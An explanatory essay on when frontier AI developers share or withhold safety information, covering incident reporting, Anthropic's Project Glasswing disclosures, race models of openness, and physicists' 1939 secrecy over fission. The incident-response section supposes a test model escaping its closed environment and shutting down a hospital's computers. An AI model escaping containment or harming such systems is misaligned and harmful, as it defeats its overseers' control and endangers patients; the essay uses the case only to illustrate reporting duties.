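# Information sharing among leading AI developers, and when secrecy is warranted

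## What developers could tell one another, and what stands in the way

Frontier developers are the handful of companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six of them as members: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum is an industry association whose members agreed in March 2025 to share some of what they learn about dangers in their models. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, is also a frontier developer but is not on the list.

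Leading AI developers compete for customers, staff and investment, and they face many of the same problems. A prompt that gets past one model's safeguards may well work on another model. A capability that one company discovers in testing may appear in a rival's model a few months later. Each company therefore holds safety-relevant information, meaning knowledge that helps a developer prevent harm, such as details of a flaw, near-miss, test result or safeguard. Each also holds knowledge that would cost it money or endanger other people if it spread.

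Developers face a more pressing decision about what to tell, and to whom, as AI takes over more of the work of building AI. They are working towards transformative capability, meaning AI able to change the economy, science or security on a very large scale, including by doing most AI research itself. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 investigating how far AI had taken over AI development at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

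A speed-up like this strengthens both the case for sharing information and the case for withholding it. The models behind it were unreleased, so nobody outside Anthropic could have found their dangers by using them. Governments and rivals also have less time to prepare than they had a year earlier. But an account of how Anthropic got faster would help others get faster too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the material was commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster, and he accepted that the redactions make METR's work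 harder to check.

### Kinds of information

Developers can most readily act on information about flaws in models and attacks on them. These attacks include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards; data poisoning, in which an attacker plants corrupted examples in a model's training data; and adversarial distillation, in which a company tries to copy a rival model's abilities by training its own model on the rival's outputs without permission. A developer that has a description of such an attack can search its own logs for it, but an attacker can learn the technique from the same description.

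Findings about dangerous capabilities come from tests of whether a model can, for instance, help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack or operate for long stretches without human direction. A rival that hears a model has one of these capabilities knows what to look for in its own next model, but a would-be attacker who hears of it learns which model to ask for help.

Developers could tell one another about incidents and near-misses. A near-miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Because nobody was harmed, the company can often keep it quiet, and other developers lose a chance to learn from it without an accident.

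Safety methods include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring what it does and filtering its output. A developer usually loses little when a rival adopts one of these methods. But it gives up part of its lead when it shares an algorithmic secret, which is an unpublished training or design method that yields more capability from the same computing power.

Governments need to know how far ahead a developer is, and how fast it is moving, to judge how long they have to prepare. But a rival that learns it has fallen behind may cut its testing short to catch up. Anthropic let METR publish an estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress but withheld the details of what drove that progress.

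Selective sharing means passing on what makes systems safer while withholding what makes them more capable. Developers would tell one another about flaws, test results, near-misses and safety methods, but keep algorithmic secrets to themselves. The two kinds of information are sometimes hard to separate. A training method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully can make it both safer and easier to sell, and describing a near-miss frankly may require revealing details of the unpublished system in which it happened.

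Information can do damage even if it doesn't help anyone build a better model. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. He distinguished several forms. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, or the news that somebody has made it work, which may be all a well-prepared reader needs. An attention hazard comes from pointing out something already public, which saves an adversary from having to search for it.

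A developer that cuts the details from a test report removes the data hazard but may leave the idea and attention hazards unchanged. Concealment is also risky, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the hidden information is valuable. Bostrom catalogued the harms that knowledge can cause and expressly left open how they compare with its benefits. Calling a finding an information hazard therefore gives a reason for caution, but the good the finding could do may still outweigh that reason.

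### Recipients

A developer shares information most narrowly when it shares with a single rival. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a binding agreement to test each other's commercial models for flaws, according to a report by The Information summarised in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026). Neither company would keep the data it gathered. Two companies can agree on terms this strict, but other developers learn nothing unless the two choose to tell them.

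A warning shared in a closed group, such as the Forum, reaches more of the companies that could use it, but it could also leak from more places. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests a dedicated body modelled on the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, through which companies in other industries exchange warnings about attacks. The new body's founders would have to settle who may join, which members may see what, who pays and who decides.

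Unlike companies, governments have the power to alert hospitals and power companies, draw on secret intelligence and order a halt. They can also penalise a company that shares information with them. In 2023 leading developers promised the White House that they would "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) uses separate indicators for sharing with companies and with government, and does not count what a developer has already made public as sharing with other companies. This exclusion is sensible because rivals can already read public reports.

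Developers' promises to governments can be loosely worded. In its safety framework, one company says it will "aim to share relevant information" with the authorities if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the company 50% on this point because words like "may" and "aim to" leave it free to share nothing.

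Outside evaluators can see information that the public cannot and report their judgement of it. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access earlier in 2026 to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It later read a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which the public can read only in redacted form. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders would have had trouble reaching either conclusion from the redacted copy, and they cannot fully check METR's conclusions. METR accepts no payment for its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown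 Calls*, but it depends on the companies for access.

Publishing information makes it available to everyone, including rivals, attackers and foreign governments, and can't be undone. But it is also the only way to reach researchers whom no company thought to share the information with privately.

### An example: flaws that an AI model found

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, after building Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws. The company held the model back from general release because it believed no developer yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the first weeks, when different facts went to different people.

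One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview worked out an attack that would let someone forge certificates and so run a fake bank website that looked genuine. The library's maintainers needed all the details immediately so they could repair it. Sharing those details with almost anyone else would have risked attacks until the repair had spread. The usual answer is coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can fix a flaw first and the public after an agreed delay. Anthropic follows the software industry's convention of publishing 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch arrives within that time. A rival AI developer had no better claim to early details than any other user of the library.

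Anthropic had more reason to disclose the capability itself. Every organisation that runs software had reason to know that a model could now find so many flaws, and Anthropic expected many other companies to have equally capable models soon, so silence would have gained little time. It published totals, including the more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws that it and its partners had found, but left out most of the specifics. The totals also advertised the model, which is a reason to look for outside checks. Part of the work was checked in this way. Of 1,752 reported flaws in open-source software that were rated high or critical and then assessed, nearly all by independent security firms, 90.6% proved real.

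Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to the model. The launch partners included Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, all competitors of Anthropic, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Begins Project Glasswing to Hunt Software Flaws With AI*. This is a form of tiered access, in which a developer publishes a finding in outline and gives the details only to vetted people. A competitor can use a model without learning how to train one, so Anthropic could help Google secure its software without revealing its own algorithmic secrets. This protection is imperfect, because a partner could break its terms and attempt adversarial distillation.

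The right answer also changed over time. Anthropic first bound its partners to confidentiality, then in May allowed them to publish what they found, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. In June it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, according to its announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

Even when information reaches the right people, they may be unable to act on it. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Much of the 90-day period remained, and Anthropic thought it was probably undercounting patches. But some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes.

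### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, terms that people often use interchangeably. Information sharing is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange of safety-relevant information among several parties. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a defined event, usually because the law requires it. Incident response means containing an incident, limiting the damage and recovering from it.

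| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously, often before any harm | After a defined event, within a set period | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Direction | Among all participants | Usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
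| Who acts | Companies, researchers, governments | The company, then the authority | Mainly the affected company |

Suppose a model being tested at one company escapes its closed environment, and an engineer stops it before it reaches anything important. The company might describe the near-miss to other developers so that they can check their own test environments. If the model instead shut down a hospital's computers, the company might have to report the incident to the authorities by a legal deadline. Its engineers would still have to stop the model and help restore the computers, regardless of what anyone had reported.

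Whether the law should require companies to report near-misses is disputed. The Forum would leave most of them to voluntary channels, arguing that broad legal duties bury serious reports under trivial ones and discourage companies from speaking freely. Its members have an interest in this position because the duties would fall on them, though the argument does not depend on that interest. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines incident reporting more broadly, to include near-misses and intelligence about threats. A legal duty would reveal near-misses that a company preferred to hide, but it would not ensure that anyone acted on them. The same paper cites evidence that only a small fraction of reported AI incidents lead to any visible response.

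### Four obstacles

Developers hold back information partly because information that strengthens a rival weakens the company that shared it, a risk that Bostrom calls a competitiveness hazard. Sharing also carries legal risk. An admission can bring a penalty or a lawsuit, and talks between competitors may breach competition law unless they fall under an antitrust safe harbour, a rule that exempts defined kinds of cooperation. Each additional recipient of information about a flaw or a capability makes misuse more likely, even if that recipient only fails to keep the information secure. Distrust can stop companies from sharing even harmless information, since a company that expects its rivals to take without giving, or to use a safety warning for commercial gain, has little reason to share first.

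## What theory says about openness in a race

Sharing can also be dangerous even without leaks or attackers, because when companies race to build the same technology, what each knows about the others affects how cautious it can be. Researchers have studied this with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Their models produce different results about openness, mostly because they differ in a few assumptions, which readers can compare with today's companies.

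### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

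The teams may also care who wins. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e = 0, the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and if e = 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. How much safety can the leader afford?

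1. The leader chooses a safety level s. To overtake it, the laggard must make up the gap by dropping its own safety to just below s − D.
2. If the laggard wins that way, its system works with a probability of about s − D. Since it values its own success at 1, winning is worth about s − D.
3. If the laggard holds back, the leader wins and succeeds with probability s. The laggard values that outcome at (1 − e)s.
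4. The laggard therefore holds back as long as s − D ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level of s = D/e when its lead, D, is smaller than e. With a larger lead, it can choose complete safety.

With a lead of D = 0.3 and maximum enmity, e = 1, the highest safety level at which the leader can stay ahead is 0.3, which gives a 70% probability of disaster. If the leader chose 0.5, the laggard could win with a level just under 0.2, and would prefer a 20% chance of success to the leader winning, which it considers worthless. If e = 0.5, the leader's highest level rises to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and the probability of disaster falls to 40%. The laggard loses in both cases, and the danger comes from the precautions the leader skips to stay ahead.

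By the same formula, if the leader gave away an algorithmic secret and its lead fell from 0.3 to 0.1, the probability of disaster would rise from 70% to 90% when enmity is 1, and from 40% to 80% when it is 0.5. But sharing might also reduce enmity, and Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies and discoveries among the ways to do so. If the lead fell only to 0.2 while enmity fell from 1 to 0.5, the leader could maintain a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.3. In this model, sharing therefore makes the race safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead.

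### Why knowing more can raise the danger

Teams can also learn how capable their rivals are without learning anything that helps them build AI. Armstrong and colleagues isolate this effect by giving each team a random capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Taking risks can easily decide the race when µ is small, but as µ grows, teams' capabilities tend to differ more and cutting corners gains them relatively little.

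They then compare three situations. With two teams, the formulas are as follows, and in each case safety cannot exceed 1.

- If neither team knows any capability, including its own, both choose s = µ/(2e).
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(1 + e). A strong team expects to win anyway and can be careful, while a weak team gambles.
- If both capabilities are public, the leader chooses s = D/e, as before.

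The overall probability of disaster is an average over all the capabilities the two teams might have. The table shows the formulas' results for two sets of values.

| Setting | Neither capability known | Each team knows its own | Both capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both rows, because a team has no special reason to gamble if it doesn't know it is weak, or to cut corners if it doesn't know its rival is close.

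As the other two columns show, when µ is large, making capabilities public is more dangerous than leaving each team to know only its own. When each team knows only its own capability, great danger requires a weak winner, and a weak team can win only if the other team is weak too. The chance that both are weak falls in proportion to 1/µ² as µ grows. When capabilities are public, great danger requires only that the two teams are close in capability, and the chance of that falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/µ. Armstrong and colleagues note, however, that publicity can be safer when both µ and enmity are low, as in the second row.

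They would therefore encourage teams to share more about their capabilities where µ and enmity are low, and to keep that knowledge private where either is high. They add that secrecy can hinder the trust teams need to agree to slow down.

### When rivals learn that they are far apart

In the race described so far, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Research rarely works that way, because a team that is behind can get lucky. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the earlier model but make winning a matter of probability. If one competitor's score exceeds the other's by d, its chance of winning is

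1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. With a score advantage of 0.3, a competitor wins 57% of the time when m = 1, 86% of the time when m = 6, and almost always when m = 20. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety level approaches D/e, so the original model is the extreme case of this one.

Knowledge of competitors' capabilities has two opposite effects. Competitors that learn they are far apart take fewer risks, because the laggard can gain little by cutting corners and the leader has less to fear from the laggard. Competitors that learn they are close together cut safety sharply, because a small advantage could win the race. When the race is less decisive, even close rivals have less reason to take risks, and the first effect outweighs the second. In one simulation, with µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities was safer than private knowledge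 when m was below about 6, and more dangerous above that.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the harm secrecy can do with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built up its own missiles rapidly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 intercontinental missiles, compared with its own 40. If the Americans had known how far ahead they were, they might have felt less need to hurry.

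The early space race shows the opposite effect. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, publicly demonstrating its ability. President Eisenhower had not prioritised speed in the American satellite programme, but now he did, and the first American satellite followed four months later. These cases make both mechanisms plausible but are weak evidence about the relative size of the two effects. They also mainly show how fast governments built things, while the model concerns how much safety competitors give up.

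Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness about capabilities helps early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which efforts will succeed. They consider private knowledge safer near the end, when a small advantage may settle the race. To apply this advice, a company would need to know how decisive the race is, and it might have to change its policy as the technology matures.

### Knowledge in exchange for restraint

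A leader might avoid the race by giving its rivals a reason not to compete. In *The IAEA Solution*, a working draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) study such a bargain. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that helps countries use nuclear energy and checks that they do not divert it to weapons.

In one model, two states invest in AI research over many periods. Each discovery brings an immediate benefit, but research can also cause accidents that harm both states. At some unknown point, a discovery produces transformative AI, which greatly benefits the state that makes it and greatly harms the other. The states can agree that the laggard will stop its research and that the leader will give it one older piece of knowledge each time the leader makes a discovery, which keeps the gap between them the same. If either state breaks the agreement, both return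 to racing.

The leader gains because it will now reach transformative AI first. The laggard gets a steady supply of useful knowledge without paying for research. Both face fewer accidents because only the leader tries out new technology, and it shares only what it has already tested.

Paying a rival to stay out of the race would often work less well than sharing knowledge with it. As the leader pulled further ahead, it would have less to fear from a renewed race and less reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and may refuse the deal at the start. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its side of the deal.

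Even so, the bargain works only under certain conditions. When the rewards of winning are high, the gap may have to be neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, both states accept the bargain if the leader is two discoveries ahead. If it is only one ahead, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good chance of catching up. If it is three or more ahead, the leader sees too little threat to make a deal. When the immediate benefits of each discovery are very large, the bargain fails whatever the gap. This is a problem for AI companies, which can sell each advance to customers long before anyone builds transformative AI.

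*The IAEA Solution* shows that such bargains do not require either side to monitor the other perfectly. A laggard that researches in secret still has to fund the work and risks an accident that would expose it, so under some conditions it does better to comply. Under others it would cheat, and a leader that expected this would not agree to share.

The historical model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology to countries that lacked it. Many of those countries objected to forgoing the weapons without getting anything in return. The final text, which the United Nations General Assembly approved in June 1968, obliged members to help one another obtain peaceful nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager argue that this promise was essential to the treaty's acceptance, though they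 acknowledge that one historian disputes whether it was meant as a trade.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows the risk of offering knowledge in exchange for restraint. Some studies have found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons, though one of these studies also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. An AI company that offered older methods to a trailing competitor would face a similar problem, because methods that improve an ordinary model may also help the competitor build a transformative one. A promise between competing companies to stop research would also have to comply with competition law.

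### Whether shared safety methods make anyone safer

Sharing only safety methods looks less risky than sharing technology in general, but a company may use the safety gain to move faster. Suppose a shared method halves the chance that a system causes a disaster, from 20% to 10%. A company willing to accept a 20% risk could then shorten its testing or release a more powerful model until the risk returned to 20%. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes such a case, in which companies' systems are as risky several years after a safety breakthrough as they were before it. The app lets users explore the trade-off between safety and performance in a model developed by Trager and four colleagues.

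How much of the improvement a company uses to gain speed depends on the choices open to it. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, capability is fixed. If a shared method halved the speed lost for each unit of safety, a laggard would have to give up twice as much safety to close the same gap. With D = 0.3 and e = 1, the leader could then maintain a safety level of 0.6 instead of 0.3, and the probability of disaster would fall from 70% to 40%. If a company can also choose to build a more powerful and riskier system, that choice may offset some or all of the gain. Sharing safety methods can therefore reduce risk by less than their technical results suggest, and a developer would need to see how rivals changed their testing and releases to know how much less.

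Safety methods could also do harm if they helped a laggard catch up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when states deploy a technology before learning how to minimise its risks. If the competitors are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not deploy a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A method that makes a system both safer and more capable could therefore lead the laggard to deploy by helping it catch up.

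### Four kinds of openness

Much of the disagreement about openness comes from treating it as a single policy. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom assessed several kinds of openness separately, mainly for their effect on the risk from AI far more advanced than any that existed then. He called his conclusions tentative.

| What a developer is open about | Main benefit | Main danger | Bostrom's judgement |
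|---|---|---|---|
| Safety methods and risks | Outsiders can help and can correct insiders' optimism | Safety details may reveal other secrets | Good, if little else leaks |
| Goals and governance | Rivals and the public have more reason to trust the project | He identifies little | Generally welcome |
| Science and source code | Useful technology spreads, and a small group is less likely to control it | The race becomes closer | Good in the near term, potentially dangerous near the arrival of advanced AI |
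| Capabilities and expected progress | Governments and the public can prepare | Rivals may race harder | Mixed |

He worries mainly that openness in science and code takes away the leader's ability to pause. He gives the example of a safeguard that needs another six months of work after the rest of the system is working, and can't be finished sooner. A developer with a long lead could take that time. If rivals were close behind because they had the same algorithms, a developer that paused might lose the lead to a less careful one. The same problem applies to a safeguard that makes a system slower or less capable.

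A developer may be able to avoid this by publishing freely at first and becoming secretive later, because discoveries published long before AI becomes dangerous will probably have spread anyway by the time the lead matters. But a company that keeps the right to stop publishing cannot also promise that everyone will share in its most advanced AI. Bostrom points out that this promise is one of the main reasons for favouring openness.

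Bostrom is more confident that openness about safety methods is beneficial. A developer can test its beliefs about a system's capabilities by using the system, but it has fewer chances to discover that it is wrong about safety, so outside critics are especially useful there. An exceptionally responsible group might fear that less careful outsiders would weaken its work. But Bostrom warns that most groups will consider themselves exceptionally responsible whether or not they are, which makes a company's confidence in its own motives a poor reason for secrecy.

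Bostrom's mixed judgement on openness about capabilities rests partly on the race model he wrote with Armstrong and Shulman. It also allows for disclosing capabilities selectively, for example to a government but not to rivals.

### When publication helps defenders

The race models assume that the danger comes from the developers' own systems. Publication can also help criminals, hostile governments and others misuse AI, and it can help people defend against that misuse. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines which side gains more.

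Attackers gain little from a publication if they already have the knowledge, would soon have found it themselves, or lack the skill or equipment to use it. Defenders gain most when an effective countermeasure is possible, they have the people and money to develop it, and they can get it to everyone who needs it. Publication favours defence when enough of these conditions hold. If attackers could use a finding immediately and nobody knew how to stop them, publishing it would mostly help the attackers.

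Software flaws often meet the conditions for defence, because a programmer can usually repair a flaw and one patch can protect every computer that installs it. Patches still take time to distribute, as the backlog of unpatched flaws in Project Glasswing showed. Shevlane and Dafoe caution against assuming that AI research follows the same pattern. If someone publishes a method for imitating voices, for example, no patch can make people better at recognising a fake. A weakness in a language model may be impossible to repair completely, and a developer cannot make everyone who has downloaded its model update their copy.

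These conditions favor different levels of openness for different findings. A new jailbreak suits coordinated disclosure, which lets other developers strengthen their safeguards before the technique becomes public. But if several companies have the same finding, any one of them can publish it, so the company most optimistic about the effects of publishing may decide for all of them. This problem is called the unilateralist's curse.

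### Where today's companies differ from the models

The race models have a single finish line, but AI companies release one system after another. A company that falls behind can still earn money and may lead again with its next release. This makes the contest less decisive and strengthens the case for openness about capabilities. The case would weaken if companies came to believe that AI could do most AI research, because a small lead might then grow quickly. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic somewhat supports that belief but does not show that a lead would become permanent.

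In the simplest model of a race, only the winner can cause a disaster. In reality, several companies release powerful systems, and any of them could cause serious harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues examine a version in which the loser's precautions matter too. Competitors then choose less safety, because each company's caution slows only itself, while others share the benefit. Since a leading company could be harmed by the companies behind it, it has a reason to share safety methods with them even if it expects to win.

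Companies' knowledge of their rivals also falls between the private-information and public-information cases. They can test a rival's released models but not its unreleased ones, so they have to guess the gap from benchmarks, product launches and rumours. An outside evaluator could correct a false belief that a rival was far ahead, the kind of mistake that drove the missile race. But it could also make two companies hurry by confirming that they were almost level. An evaluator that reports on safety without ranking the companies' capabilities would avoid some of that danger.

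Caution does not always slow a company down. Customers may pay more for a reliable AI system, and an accident can lead to lawsuits or new laws that delay the company responsible. The race models also assume that competitors know exactly how likely their systems are to cause a disaster, which no company does. A company that underestimates the danger will take more risk than the models predict, even without a close rival. Information about flaws and near-misses corrects that error, a benefit the models leave out.

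The simplest models give competitors no way to make and enforce agreements, but real companies can sign contracts, and governments can inspect companies and impose penalties. Stafford and Trager argue that information matters differently when rivals deal with each other repeatedly, because each must know something about what the other is doing to respond to a broken promise. Two companies that would race harder after learning they were equally advanced might need that same information to agree to slow down.

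## Physicists and the fission papers, 1939 to 1945

In 1939 a few physicists tried to keep a dangerous discovery from Nazi Germany, with no contract, law or inspector to enforce secrecy. They had just learned that a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus, can split a uranium nucleus in two. This process, called fission, releases energy. If it also released neutrons, those could split more nuclei and release more neutrons, in a chain reaction that could run a power station or explode in a bomb.

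The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933, before anyone knew of fission. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart used letters and interviews to reconstruct what Szilard did about it. Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists show dangerous results only to colleagues in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries. Britain's leading physicists found secrecy alien to science and thought his chain reaction unworkable, which it was by the methods he then had in mind. According to *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of a study of Szilard, the patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military.

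### The agreement that failed

Szilard was in New York when news of fission arrived in January 1939. He urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep further work secret, and Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Fermi and Szilard both wanted to be cautious, but to Fermi this meant playing down an unlikely danger, and to Szilard it meant assuming the danger was real.

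On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival group in Paris. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to bombs, said that physicists in New York were discussing whether to stop publishing, and promised to cable if they decided anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris and mentioned his own work on fission, but not secrecy. The French heard no more for weeks and assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In mid-March they reported in the journal *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

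The Columbia physicists had found the same thing independently. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's view and asked the journal to delay publication.

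When Fermi and Szilard learned of the French article, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission releases, which would show whether a chain reaction could sustain itself. He also expected that Joliot-Curie would eventually have to withhold results too, because the Americans could read French findings without sharing their own.

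On 31 March Szilard and the Austrian physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled a fuller plan to Paris. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, which would establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, doubted that secrecy would work but agreed to cooperate. Several American laboratories joined, as did John Tate, who edited the *Physical Review* and saw nearly every important American physics paper before it appeared.

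The French called the plan reasonable but too late, and told Szilard that they would publish. Weart found several reasons in their later recollections. Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists. His team thought a bomb was many years away, because they imagined one made from tons of natural uranium. They expected nuclear power much sooner, and needed to publish first to raise money for it. They could hardly believe that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact that as far as they knew came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. An American news release had also wrongly implied that a laboratory in Washington had already announced their discovery. In the US government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the physicist Henry Smyth instead blamed the French decision on a letter in the *Physical Review*.

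Joliot-Curie wrote to Szilard on 19 April to explain himself. He accepted an agreement in principle, but said it could work only if it covered every laboratory able to study the question.

Columbia released its papers. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. One of them warned the British government. In Germany, physicists sent separate letters to the education ministry and the War Office. Weart concludes that the French article set off official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

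### The unilateralist's curse

Szilard's plan was open to the unilateralist's curse, because any one group could end the secrecy for everyone by publishing. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) shows that this problem arises even when everyone wants the common good, as long as each relies on their own judgement.

Suppose that publishing a finding would do harm, and that each of five groups has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The probability that all five stay silent is 0.9⁵, or 0.59, so the chance that at least one publishes is 41%. With ten groups it is 65%. If the five groups voted instead and followed the majority, at least three would have to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is about 0.9%.

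Giving every group a veto would create the opposite problem. If publication would do good and each group had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, at least one would veto it 41% of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone in such cases. The EA Forum, a discussion site, lists ways to apply this principle: groups can decide together, consult one another before acting, or adopt a norm of deferring to the others. Fermi and Joliot-Curie held similar views of the danger, and both doubted that secrecy could succeed. Fermi did not publish in March 1939 because he had agreed to follow the majority, whereas Joliot-Curie had made no such agreement.

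The French decision only partly fits the theory. Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone acts purely for the common good, but the French also feared losing credit and money. The groups' judgements weren't independent either. Physicists who read the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the 41%. But a group that expects its rivals to publish has a reason to publish first, which raises it.

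*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people who know they are fallible will act more cautiously, which weakens the curse. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. Szilard's story gives this objection some support, because he was almost alone in taking the danger seriously in 1935, and a strong norm of deferring to colleagues might have silenced him.

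### Journals agree to a review

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Scientists in the United States, which was still neutral, kept publishing. Their government had set up a uranium committee but did nothing about secrecy. In April 1940 an admiral who attended one of its meetings suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

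In February Szilard had already sent the *Physical Review* his calculations for a nuclear reactor, a device that sustains a controlled chain reaction, and asked the journal not to print them yet. He also persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student working with Fermi, to hold back his doctoral thesis. Szilard recognised that withholding papers would do the most harm to physicists who had not yet made their names, and proposed a fund to pay them extra.

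That spring Anderson and Fermi measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. The reactor Szilard had in mind needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons, because slow neutrons are more likely to split uranium. It also had to absorb very few neutrons. The result suggested that graphite, a form of carbon, would work, and graphite was far easier to obtain than the main alternative, heavy water. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the value, Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, who headed Columbia's physics department, later made the same request, and Fermi complied.

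In late May Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper about uranium-238, the common form of uranium. Turner predicted that in a reactor it would change in steps into a new element that could itself undergo fission. This was plutonium, later used in the Nagasaki bomb. According to Weart, Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. Turner agreed to have the *Physical Review* delay his paper.

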